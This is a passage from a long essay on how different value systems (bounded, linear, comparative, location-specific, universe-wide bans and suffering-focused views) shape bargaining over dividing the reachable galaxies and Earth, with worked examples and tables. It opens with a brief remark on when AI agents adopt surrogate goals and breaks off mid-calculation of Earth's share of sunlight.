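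When an agent adopts a surrogate goal could matter as much as how the goal is designed. An agent that already has the goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting to adopt the goal later, does not yet care about those threats and might demand too much, and its rivals might then refuse to cooperate with the scheme. The agent may therefore have to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. Precautions against dangerous AI could prevent this. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. DiGiovanni also reports that AI models in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about these schemes, even with substantial explanation.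 An agent that can bind itself before it understands the alternatives might make a crude commitment that rules them out.

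## Which value systems would refuse a share of the cosmos

The offers a party will accept depend on how much it values part of the reachable universe compared with the whole, whether it adopted its values for leverage or always held them. Some people would be content with one galaxy, while others would consider half of the galaxies no better than none.

To compare value systems, suppose two equally strong parties have three ways to settle who gets the reachable galaxies. They can split the galaxies evenly, toss a fair coin for all of them, or fight a war that destroys a tenth and leaves the winner with the rest. Each party scores the outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

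### Values that depend on a party's own share

Let s be the share of the galaxies that a party gets. People with bounded values gain nothing from more than a limited share, k, so their score is s/k until it reaches 1. The majority in Forethought's example roughly fit this description, because a good society in the Milky Way would almost fully satisfy them. Their k is about one galaxy in 20 billion.

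For people with linear values, the score is s. Total utilitarians are the usual example, but Forethought notes that selfish aims can be linear too. Someone might value 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them.

Someone with comparative values wants to have more than a rival. If their share is s and the rival's is r, their score is (1 + s − r)/2. Forethought imagines people who want more galactic-scale art installations than their cosmic rival has. Britain similarly measured its navy against its rivals' after 1889, aiming for as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined, though it wanted them for security.

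A party with location-specific values scores an outcome 1 if its share includes a particular place and 0 if it does not. Many believers value the Temple Mount in this way and would not accept another site in its place.

| Values | Score | Even split | Coin toss for everything | War that destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | s/k, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
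| Comparative | (1 + s − r)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Location-specific | 1 with the place, 0 without it | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The bounded party is the easiest to satisfy. It would prefer even a millionth of the galaxies to a coin toss or a war, since a millionth is still 20,000 galaxies. The location-specific party cares only about which half it gets. Two such parties can both score 1 if they want different places, but if they want the same place, they have to toss a coin for it because they cannot divide it.

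The comparative party doesn't object to the war, because on average its rival loses as much as it does. It would even burn one of its own galaxies to destroy two of the rival's. When both parties have comparative values, their scores add up to 1, so neither can gain unless the other loses. A comparative party can still make a deal with a linear one. The linear party accepts any share above 45% and the comparative party any share above 50%, so both would rather split the cosmos 48% to 52% in the comparative party's favor than fight.

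Even on a bounded view of value, each extra unit of good that humanity adds can matter almost as much as the last. In *Better Futures* (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill points out that this depends on what the bound applies to. Some people might think that extra good matters less the more good the whole universe contains. If the universe is full of alien civilisations, humanity can add only a little to that total, and a smooth curve of value against total good is almost straight over such a small range.

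For example, let T be the total good in the universe, in units where filling all the reachable galaxies adds 1, and let the value of the universe be T/(T + 1,000). If T is already 1,000, filling half of the reachable galaxies raises the value by 0.000125, and filling all of them raises it by 0.00025. People with these values would therefore bargain almost exactly like a party with linear values. One galaxy would satisfy them only if the bound applied to what humanity adds. MacAskill thinks that views with that kind of bound face serious theoretical problems, but people can want a limited amount for themselves without any theory of value.

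### Why linear values are not sacred

People with linear values can sound like fanatics. In one of MacAskill's examples, someone chooses between a guaranteed good society confined to the solar system and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and otherwise ends in human extinction. With 10²² stars within reach, a person with linear values would value the gamble at least 10¹⁷ times as much as the guaranteed society.

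The same reasoning can produce a refusal that looks like devotion to something sacred. Suppose a weak linear party has only a one in a million chance of winning a war, and its rival offers it the Milky Way, which has more stars than anyone could ever visit. The party refuses because it expects to get the equivalent of 18,000 galaxies by fighting (a millionth of 20 billion, less the tenth that the war destroys). It would accept an offer of 19,000 galaxies, so it refused the Milky Way only because one galaxy was too few.

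Holders of a sacred value object to the exchange itself, whereas this party objected only to the amount. It would give up any galaxy for two others of the same quality, and it would rather have half of the galaxies for certain than fight for all of them. It is also indifferent between the even split and the coin toss, so it is easy to bargain with when something really cannot be divided. A person could value galaxies linearly and also believe that nobody may sell them for money, but the refusal to sell would then come from the second belief.

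### Why trade adds little between linear values

A linear party is willing to share, but it may not gain much by trading with another linear party. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that gains from trade are especially unlikely when most people's values are linear and give the distant future as much weight as the present. When a bounded party deals with a linear one, each can give up what matters little to it. Two linear parties have less to trade because both want every galaxy and value the last one as much as the first.

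The two parties could still gain by filling all the galaxies with something they both valued. Suppose each party values this shared use at a fraction q of its own best use of the same resources. Each then scores q, compared with 0.5 from an even split, so the shared use is better only if q is above 0.5. Even a perfect shared use would only double each party's score.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that q will often be high, because they expect each view's best use of resources to be very specific. MacAskill argues that the best possible experiences may be far better than almost all others, so a small departure from the ideal could lose most of the value. Some of the evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey measured intensity rather than value, and human memories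 are a weak guide to the experiences of minds that don't exist yet.

Similar values can make trade harder. In the essay, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument applies best to values that have almost nothing in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as happy civilisations, and cares almost nothing about simulations of anyone else. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is 1,000 times better for them than one galaxy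 of their own simulations.

But each owner would do even better by continuing to make simulations while the others switch, and Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts. The gains also depend on the number of owners. If there were only two, both would have to value the happy civilisations more than half as much as their own simulations to gain from the trade. This kind of trade therefore offers much more to a large population of small owners than to two powerful blocs.

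Without gains from trade, two parties with linear utility have a reason to settle only because war is destructive. In the example, each accepts any share above 0.45, so the bargaining range is 0.1 wide. If each side thinks it has a 56% chance of winning, no split is acceptable to both.

### Values that no region can satisfy

People with universe-wide values care about what happens everywhere, including in their rival's galaxies. If the rival uses its galaxies in a way they object to, how they view an even split depends on whether they want to prevent every violation, reduce total harm, or improve the average or overall pattern.

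Under a ban, the score is 1 if nobody breaks the rule anywhere and 0 otherwise. Preservers who want no settlement anywhere therefore score 0 under every division. They would prefer the coin toss, which gives them an even chance of scoring 1 and so an expected score of 0.5. The war would have the same expected score, unless wrecking galaxies broke the rule, in which case even victory would score 0.

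If the ban covers the whole universe and aliens have already settled a galaxy beyond our reach, every option scores 0 and the preservers have no reason to fight. To avoid this, they would have to limit the ban to places that people from Earth could affect.

Other people want to reduce the total amount of something bad, such as suffering. If suffering is proportional to the number of galaxies the rival uses, their score is 1 − b, where b is the fraction of the original galaxies that contain suffering. An even split scores 0.5, so these people can accept a division. But the war scores 0.55, the average of 1 for a win and 0.1 for a loss. A loss scores above 0 because the galaxies the war destroyed contain no suffering.

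This calculation ignores the suffering that the war itself would cause. If the war caused more than a twentieth of the suffering that the rival would cause by using every galaxy, the even split would be better. The parties could also bargain over how the rival uses its galaxies. Suppose the rival could remove 90% of the suffering by giving up 5% of what it values. If an even split included that condition, the people who want to reduce suffering would score 0.95 and the rival would score 0.475, both higher than they could expect from the war. Such a condition would help holders of a ban only if it removed every violation.

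The third possibility is that people care about an average across the whole population. Suppose they fill their share, x, with excellent lives that count as 1, and the rival fills the rest with lives that count as 0. If the rival puts m times as many lives in each galaxy, the average is

x / (x + m(1 − x))

If both parties create the same number of lives per galaxy, an even split of the galaxies scores 0.5. If the rival creates nine times as many lives in each galaxy, the same split scores 0.1, and the party would need 90% of the galaxies to score 0.5. If the rival leaves its galaxies empty, the split scores 1. The party therefore could not work out what its half was worth from a treaty that settled only who owned each galaxy.

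| Universe-wide value | Even split | Coin toss for everything | War that destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, or 0 if the damage breaks the ban |
| Running total of something bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55, less the harm that the war causes |
| Average | 0.1 to 1, depending on the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average utilitarians, who care about average welfare, may become easier to bargain with if the universe already contains a very large population that nobody's choices affect. They prove that, as this background population grows, average utilitarians rank their options more and more like people who subtract a fixed threshold, the background population's average welfare, from each life's welfare and add up the results.

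Suppose the background population is 1,000 times as large as the population the reachable galaxies could hold, and its average welfare is 0. The even split and the coin toss are then equally good, and the war is about a tenth worse, as they are for a linear party. A rival that creates nine times as many lives in each galaxy lowers the value of an even split by only about 0.4%. Nobody knows whether the background population is that large. Tarsney and Thomas make a good case that it is much larger than the present human population, since Earth alone has had an immense number of animals, but how it compares with the population of a fully settled universe depends on how many aliens there are.

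Other parties can manipulate people who care about average welfare if there is no large background population. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who can only exchange messages. The Andromedans breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof. This pulls the average towards zero, which gives the inhabitants of the Milky Way reason to create any life that is better than bland, as the Andromedans wanted. The inhabitants of the Milky Way cannot manipulate the Andromedans in the same way, because events in the Milky Way do not change which of the Andromedans' choices add most to total welfare.

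Under some value systems, additional good things soon add little value, but even a few bad things matter a great deal. MacAskill considers people who add up goods and bads separately and think there is a limit to how much each total can matter. Suppose one good star system gets them halfway to the limit for goods, and one terrible system does the same for bads. If all but one of 10²² systems are wonderful and the remaining one is terrible, it cancels half the value of the others. These people would ask for very little territory, but they would want a say over what happens in every star system.

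### Where actual moral positions fall

Total utilitarians count welfare wherever it occurs, so their values are universe-wide as well as linear, and they can benefit from what their rival does. If the rival's use of a galaxy is 30% as good as the utilitarian one, an even split scores 0.65 and the war scores 0.585. But if the rival fills its galaxies with misery as intense as the joy the utilitarians would create, the utilitarians have no more reason to avoid the war than a comparative party does.

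The philosophers Knutsson and Vinding, who defend a strong focus on suffering, say the most popular purely negative form of utilitarianism is probably the view that people should minimise total suffering, especially extreme suffering. They describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", which suggests that people who share their view would want galaxies mainly to prevent harm there. Such people might refuse the whole universe as a gift if they had to populate it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that strict negative utilitarians would rather create nothing than a world with billions of ecstatic people and one brief toothache. But they would still prefer one toothache to two, so they can bargain over how much suffering a settled universe contains.

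Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, has serious reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. Knutsson and Vinding warn against assuming that people who focus on suffering must favor destruction. Many such people accept other moral rules, such as rights that protect people's lives, and these would count against a war even if they calculated that it would reduce suffering.

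Weaker versions of the view give happiness some weight. MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things. With a weight of ten, a galaxy that is 95% good and 5% bad is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, but one that is 90% good and 10% bad is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. People with these values might welcome or oppose a rival's settlements depending on fairly small differences in how the rival runs them.

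Views with a lexical threshold hold that no amount of mild suffering can be as bad as some amount of extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses placing the threshold where suffering becomes unbearable, or where the sufferer could not consent to it. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, explains that people with such views can still compare amounts and probabilities. He gives the example of choosing between helping a billion small beings that each have a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering and a million larger ones that each have a 51% chance. The first group is expected to include 100 million beings capable of it and the second only 510,000, so a standard calculation favors the first. A party with this view might refuse to allow extreme suffering in exchange for any number of happy lives or any amount of money, yet accept a division that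 halved the expected amount of extreme suffering.

Some suffering-focused views come closer to a real ban. Knutsson and Vinding describe a principle, proposed by Ohlsson in 1979, under which it is always wrong to benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Someone who follows it could not run a galaxy in which a few people suffered terribly for everyone else's benefit. It is less clear whether they could sign a treaty that let a rival run one, especially if the rival would do so anyway. That depends on whether signing counts as taking part in the forbidden trade-off.

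Religious duties can be universal without requiring believers to own the whole universe. In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus tells his followers to preach "to every creature". Christians could do this in a divided universe if the treaty let missionaries travel and speak. The Qur'an states that there is "no compulsion in religion", which many Muslims read as a rule against forced conversion. Believers who reject forced conversion could share the galaxies with people of other faiths. But a movement that required everyone everywhere to worship correctly would in effect ban unbelief, and a single unbeliever anywhere would violate that ban.

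People who want to preserve nature also differ in what they would accept. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who writes, "Respecting nature means respecting the ways in which nature trades values". For Hettinger, this includes respecting nature's painful killings, so he would presumably reject Tomasik's suggestion that some ecologists might be satisfied with lifelike robot animals that do not suffer. But his argument concerns living things and does not obviously extend to lifeless galaxies. In practice, conservationists often accept a share. In 2022, governments agreed to a target of protecting 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. The preservers in the running example are more extreme, since they would refuse even nine-tenths of the galaxies.

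Human-only aims could fall into several classes. Someone who wants present-day humanity and its descendants to live well has bounded values if they think a modest population is enough, and linear values if they think more humans are always better. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilisation settling the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² similar lives as computer simulations. Total utilitarians who count simulated people would therefore regard a galaxy reserved for biological humans as almost entirely wasted. If people with human-only aims also insisted that nobody create artificial minds anywhere, their aims would include a ban, and they would refuse to divide the galaxies with those utilitarians.

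Few of these positions therefore rule out every division. Those that do include a demand that something never happen anywhere, and people can attach that demand to almost any cause. A movement's name and how passionately its members speak are poor guides to whether they make this demand. A better test is to ask them whether they would prefer one violation to a billion.

### Whether reflection would remove sacred values

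Such absolute demands might disappear, because many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning that advanced AI could help people correct. Forethought expects that each person will be able to run billions of simulations of how their views would change over millions of years of thought. If sacred values come from confusion, very few might remain after that much reflection.

Forethought doubts that most people would let the results of ethical reflection guide them. Some might set limits in advance, so that their reflection could never contradict environmentalism, a particular religion, or the overriding importance of biological humans. Politicians already do something similar when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve its aims. Other people might not want to reflect on a particular choice. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present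 even though they suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers.

Forethought suspects that most people today would find such reflection senseless, expect it to change little, or see their more reflective self as alien and unwelcome. It offers no survey evidence, so this is an informed guess about people now and is even less reliable for people with AI advisers. Baron and Leshner's experiments offer some support, since most absolute answers did not change when challenged.

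Reflection might also leave some refusals in place because they involve no mistake. A ban on settling any galaxy may be unattractive, but it does not depend on a false belief or a contradiction. More thought could even make people less willing to share. Some who now want only a few galaxies protected might conclude that consistency requires protecting every galaxy. Forethought compares present moral views to walkers who have taken only a few steps from the same spot in slightly different directions, and who could end up very far apart after 100 miles.

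Sacred commitments do change, but not always because people have thought them through. Nineteenth-century Mormons regarded polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of their church announced that he had received a revelation to end it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This suggests that believers can sincerely give up a sacred practice when their own religious authorities approve the change, though the change may reflect who had power rather than who had the better argument.

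Negotiators could try to require groups to reflect before receiving any galaxies. Some philosophers have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would work through its moral disagreements before making irreversible decisions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that this proposal sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice, and that markets and democratic institutions accommodate reasonable disagreement better. The risk would be especially serious for people who reject open-ended reflection, since somebody would have to decide when they had thought enough. If the settlers decided, the preservers could reasonably suspect that they would have to keep reflecting until they agreed to share.

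## Whether astronomical scale makes stakes easier to divide

The reachable universe contains so much to share that its size might make disagreements easier to settle, even if people's values don't change. But its size can also make some disagreements worse, and it doesn't help settle others.

### Many galaxies and modest wants

When India and Pakistan divided the viceroy's carriages, the single horn left over caused trouble because one side had to go without it. If two parties divided 20 billion galaxies and argued over the last one, the loser would give up only one part in 20 billion of the total. MacAskill also notes that the universe is roughly uniform at very large scales. For somebody who only wants to fill galaxies with happy lives, one large region is about as good as another.

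Smaller regions are less interchangeable. Forethought expects that some groups may want star systems with rocky planets they can live on, while others want to preserve especially beautiful parts of space or care most about our own solar system. These differences make division easier if each group wants a different place, but not if two groups want the same one, because there is no second copy of it in the other 20 billion galaxies. Every early expedition also has to start near Earth, so whoever controls the launch sites could stop everybody else from leaving, even if the probes cost very little.

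The case for easier division also relies on bounded values, which are values that a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. If 1,000 movements each wanted a galaxy to themselves, they would take 0.000005% of the total. Forethought recommends giving easily satisfied views the small share they need, because everyone else would give up so little. However, a galaxy of their own would not satisfy people who also object to what others do elsewhere.

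### A swap between near and far

Scale helps most when the parties want different parts of the universe. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends, with "exotic" ones, such as creating as much wellbeing as possible. Mundane values mostly concern nearby places and the near future, and human-sized quantities are enough to satisfy them. Exotic values apply equally to all times and places, and more resources always satisfy them further.

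The essay describes a possible future in which space is divided into shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people drive to work and go to parties much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people have mechanical bodies or live in simulations. The most distant galaxies are used to satisfy exotic values, and might contain nothing that people today would recognize as a life.

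A footnote puts numbers on the deal. Let x be the second side's share of the near resources and y its share of the far ones. The two sides score

First side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Second side: x + 100y

Suppose one side cares 100 times as much about the near resources as about the far ones, and the other side has the opposite priorities. If they split everything evenly, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the first side takes everything near and the second takes everything far, each scores 100. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions yield this second division if the even split is the disagreement point.

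Now suppose that the second side also cares most about what is near, so that its score is 100x + y.

| Division | Scores if they want different parts | Scores if both want the near part |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50.5 and 50.5 | 50.5 and 50.5 |
| Near to the first side, far to the second | 100 and 100 | 100 and 1 |
| Far to the first side, near to the second | 1 and 1 | 1 and 100 |

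In the last column, the scores always add up to 101, so one side can gain only what the other loses. The swap no longer helps, and the only reason left to make a deal is to avoid the losses of fighting. Making the far part a million times larger would not change this if both sides still cared 100 times as much about the near part.

When the sides want different parts, the swap works even if one side is much stronger. Suppose that without a deal the first side would hold nine-tenths of both the near and far parts. It would score 90.9 and the second side 10.1. Both would still prefer the swap, which gives each 100. A small minority could therefore get nearly all the distant galaxies from a majority that hardly wanted them.

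The essay acknowledges that it seems troubling to call a deal fair when it gives one value system 99% of the stars, but argues that counting stars is a poor way to measure what each side gets. This argument is convincing if the side that gets 1% really is indifferent to distant stars, but much less so if its members haven't thought about them yet.

### Four premises and a 5% estimate

The author puts the chance of something like this outcome at roughly 5%, by multiplying estimates for four premises.

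| Premise | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation takes place | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| Persistence | The allocation lasts | 30% |

The author calls the multiplication naive. Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and some of the premises are connected. For example, if the two sides keep wanting different things, they have less reason to break the deal. The 5% is also the chance of only one particular arrangement, and the parties might divide the galaxies successfully in some other way.

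In support of its first premise, *Stratified Utopia* argues that markets, bargaining, a single ruler with both kinds of values, and even war would all lead to a similar division. In a war, on its account, each side would spend most of its strength on the places it cared about most. A reader replied that a war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. That seems right for an early war, because an army that controlled Earth's surroundings could also decide who left for the distant galaxies. Both sides would therefore have to fight for the same place.

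The second premise fails if one value system gains nearly all the power. It also weakens if people build AI with strange goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because such an AI would compete for the distant galaxies. Aliens could also leave humanity with fewer galaxies. The essay cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years, by which time it controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The essay raises the concern that this might be too few to satisfy mundane values. But if one galaxy nearly satisfies those values, even 100,000 is plenty, and the shortage would mainly affect people with linear values.

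The third premise depends on what people will want. The author reports that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties feels nothing when they imagine a universe ten times larger, but acknowledges that people may react differently to a real offer. Somebody with modest wants could also tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI might then compete for galaxies its owner never cared about. Competition for status could have the same effect, though the author doubts it, because people show off with expensive possessions rather than heavy ones, and distant galaxies would be cheap because there are so many. Status competition would then leave the distant galaxies alone but worsen the competition for scarce places near Earth.

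The reader who doubted the claim about war also pointed out that two visions of a good future can each be terrible by the other's standards. One person may think wild nature is full of horrible suffering, while another thinks life in a world managed by AI would be torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about quantity, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But someone could care only about whether any suffering exists on Earth. The author thinks such people are rare but has no good answer for them. The author also treats disputes over sacred sites as an exception.

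The author is least confident in the fourth premise. A binding contract or weapons that favored defenders could make the division last. The 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that attackers will eventually have the advantage, because no known defense would stop self-copying machines that studied a target and redesigned their weapons to defeat it. Its author acknowledges that this is a minority view. If this view is correct, people who kept only Earth and a few nearby stars would depend on the restraint of neighbors with billions of times their resources.

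### What people want once they are rich

The argument for easier division assumes that people's wants will still be mainly bounded when they bargain. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. Most people want some things, such as comfort, that quickly lose value as they get more, and other things that lose value slowly or not at all. They spend mostly on the first kind while they are poor, but once they are extremely rich, nearly all their remaining resources go to the second.

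MacAskill writes such preferences as f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on the first kind of want, y is what they spend on the second, and f flattens as x grows. Suppose f(x) is 100x/(1 + x), which can never exceed 100. The first units spent on comfort are worth much more than units spent on the linear want, but after nine units, each further unit is worth more when spent on the linear want. So somebody with nine units would spend them all on comfort. With 100 units, they would spend 91 on the linear want, and with a million, more than 99.99%.

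This could turn people with modest wants into rivals for every galaxy. Many of their linear wants might be selfish. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when bargaining takes place, altruists will make up only about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences.

Present-day evidence for the effect is mixed. Forethought estimates that billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away only about $50 billion a year. This suggests that great wealth does not by itself make people spend mostly on others. But billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, so giving may account for 20% to 50% of what they spend. The figures are also weak evidence about whether billionaires have linear selfish wants. And no billionaire has been rich enough to buy a star system, so we can only guess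 what people that rich would want.

People who start out with linear wants might also gain influence over time. Those who care as much about the far future as the present have more reason to save, so their share of wealth could keep growing. This would matter only if the bargain came late enough for their savings to accumulate.

Even then, the parties could divide the galaxies to avoid a destructive war, but they would lose the option of a trade between nearby and distant resources in which each gives up little.

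### Bargaining early or late

If wealth changes what people want, the date of the bargain affects who gets what. Suppose the person in the last example owns nothing yet and bargains over 100 units with a party that has purely linear values. Both get nothing if the talks fail. The Nash solution gives the person 9.5 units and the linear party 90.5. With 9.5 units, the person has almost everything they badly wanted, so the linear party can keep the rest.

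Now suppose they bargain later, when the person already owns nine units and would keep them if the talks failed. Each further unit is worth the same to both parties, so the solution gives each of them 50 units. The linear party would have done much better by bargaining early.

The advantage of an early bargain can disappear when the stakes are very large. If the parties bargained early over 10,000 units, the person would get about 4,960, almost half, because even a poor person can foresee using them for the linear want. An early bargain would favor the linear party at this scale only if people gave the linear want very little weight. For example, if each unit spent on it were worth a thousandth as much to the person, they would settle for about 99 of the 10,000 units. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much people today care about what happens in distant galaxies.

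An early bargain would have to be over claims to galaxies that nobody had reached yet. MacAskill suggests that it might also go well because people who do not yet know what they would value after long reflection may agree to a process that seems fair from every side. Once they have reflected, they will know which process favors them.

But ignorance can also produce deals that people later regret. Someone who sold a claim to a million galaxies for a comfortable life might want the claim back after becoming rich, and would then have a reason to break the contract. Even if the contract were unbreakable, the seller's descendants might reasonably complain that the buyers had taken advantage of people who did not understand what they were selling.

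Uncertainty about the size of the universe could support an early deal too. Suppose there is an even chance that the parties will find one galaxy or 1,000. One party has linear values, and the other wants only one galaxy. If they agree to split whatever they find evenly, the linear party expects 250.25 galaxies, and the other expects to get 75% of what it wants. If the other party instead gets the first galaxy and the linear party gets the rest, the linear party expects 499.5 galaxies, and the other is sure to get everything it wants.

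*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) takes this idea further. Total utilitarians might reason that they should have agreed to give up influence in a universe as small as ours in return for influence in much larger ones, and that they should now act as if they had. The essay accepts that this may not persuade them. In the example, a linear party that found only one galaxy would want to back out, like Powell's loser after the coin toss. Total utilitarians in our universe have even less to hold them to such a deal, because nobody signed one.

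### Rules that must hold in every galaxy

For people who want to ban something everywhere, more space means more places where somebody could break the ban. Suppose a movement wants no torture in any settled galaxy. People settle ten billion galaxies, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, independent of the others. The chance that there is no violation anywhere is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%

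With a single galaxy, the ban would almost certainly hold. To have a 99% chance of the ban holding in all ten billion, the movement would need to reduce the risk of a violation in each to about one in a trillion.

With the same numbers, people who want as little torture as possible should expect violations in about ten of the ten billion galaxies. They get nearly everything they want, while the movement with the ban fails almost completely.

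The calculation assumes that violations are independent. If every galaxy relied on the same enforcement system, the risks would be linked. If that system had a 1% chance of containing a flaw that allowed violations, and otherwise never failed, the ban would have a 99% chance of holding however many galaxies people settled. The movement would need to set up such a system before the settlers left, because messages between distant settlements are slow and later generations might reject the rule.

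*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* sets out what such a system would need to prevent disasters that could destroy a galactic civilisation. It would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, detect every dangerous activity, be able to stop it, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. The author compares some of these requirements to a description of God and admits that the result sounds authoritarian. People who care about independence might therefore object to the enforcement system more than to the ban.

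The essay also argues that even a tiny risk makes disaster almost certain given enough time. This is true if the risk per century stays above some fixed level greater than zero. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk would never reach 2%. Nobody knows whether the risk would fall like this or whether new technology would keep raising it.

Distance offers some protection against disasters, since a catastrophe cannot catch settlers who are moving away fast enough. According to a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the expansion of space will have cut off the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, from everything else in 100 to 150 billion years. But distance does not help people who want a ban, because a violation in a region nobody can reach still counts, and nobody can stop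 it or find out about it.

The preservers' ban on all settlement would be simpler to enforce, because no one would live in the galaxies it protected. They would need to prevent launches from inhabited places. But a single failure could be disastrous for them, because one ship carrying self-copying machines could settle galaxy after galaxy.

Supporters of a ban may have a reason to bargain if the ban is very hard to keep. Suppose the movement against torture had an even chance of winning a war, and the ban had only about a 0.005% chance of holding after a victory. Fighting would then have about a 1 in 44,000 chance of producing a lasting ban. Members who judged options by their expected results and cared even slightly about anything else might instead accept a deal that greatly reduced torture. Members who gave the ban lexical priority would still prefer fighting to a deal that gave the ban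 no chance.

### Choices that everyone has to share

Some decisions can't be divided among the parties, however much space there is. The parties can give each group its own galaxies, but they still have to decide who makes the division, whether a majority can overrule a minority, and which rules apply to everyone. Forethought warns that a majority could forbid things that matter greatly to a minority, even if the majority hardly cares about them. As a present-day example, it cites the laws in most rich countries against distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs.

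The method of deciding can matter as much as who takes part. Forethought distinguishes procedures that try to give everyone what they want from procedures that combine people's best guesses about what is right, and the two can produce very different results. A group that would do well under one method and badly under the other might refuse to begin talks until the parties had chosen a method.

Dangerous technology creates another shared decision. Some physicists think that empty space might collapse into a more stable state, and that the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* gives a 50% chance that such a collapse is possible, though this is only a best guess. If somebody could trigger one deliberately, neighbors who had divided all the galaxies between them would still need a common rule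 against doing so and a way to inspect each other.

Many other rules can differ from place to place. Two distant galaxies could have different marriage laws without harming each other. The parties could also compensate a group that lost a shared decision. Suppose a linear party holds half of the galaxies, and a common safety rule makes each of them worth 5% less to it. Raising its share to about 52.6% would make up for the loss (0.526 × 0.95 ≈ 0.5). Scale makes this kind of compensation easy to adjust. Compensation would not work for a group that held its independence sacred, since such a group might see the extra galaxies as a bribe to accept inspectors.

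### How the effect differs between values

More space therefore helps some parties and harms others.

| Values | Effect of having more galaxies | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Easier to satisfy | The holders become rich and find that they have linear wants too |
| Linear | Little change, because half is still half | The parties make a deal before they know how much there is |
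| Comparative | Little change, because one side's lead is the other's deficit | The rivals compete over something scarce instead, such as places near Earth |
| Location-specific | Easier if rivals want other places, no help if they want the same one | The parties come to care about different places |
| A ban on something everywhere | Harder to satisfy | A reliable system of enforcement is in place before settlement |
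| A running total of something bad | Little change in the proportion of galaxies affected | Settlers far away become harder to supervise |

Some of the premises behind these judgments need no evidence, such as that the swap helps whenever the sides rank near and far differently enough, and that a ban fails if anyone breaks it once. Most of the others are empirical. Astronomers can estimate how many galaxies are within reach and may one day learn whether aliens have taken some of them. But nobody has yet built the weapons that would determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage between stars, or designed the institutions that the chance of a violation in each galaxy depends on.

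Researchers can more easily investigate how much people care about distant galaxies. They could ask people today what they would accept in exchange for a claim to a million galaxies, and count how many would refuse any offer. The answers might change once people were rich enough to use the galaxies, so researchers would also need to check whether wealthier people already ask for more.

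## Earth and the places of human origin as contested sites

Earth could be the hardest thing to allocate even if the parties agree about every distant galaxy. A group that wants as much space as possible gives up almost nothing by leaving Earth to others. But several groups may want Earth itself, and nothing in the other galaxies can replace it for the groups that don't get it.

### Earth's share of cosmic resources

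Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, roughly three millionths of the Sun's. Ord puts the number of reachable stars between 10²¹ and 10²³. If there are 10²² of them and their average mass equals the Sun's, Earth's mass is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of their total, which is about the same fraction as a two-gram coin is of Earth's mass.

Earth's share of sunlight is the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share is

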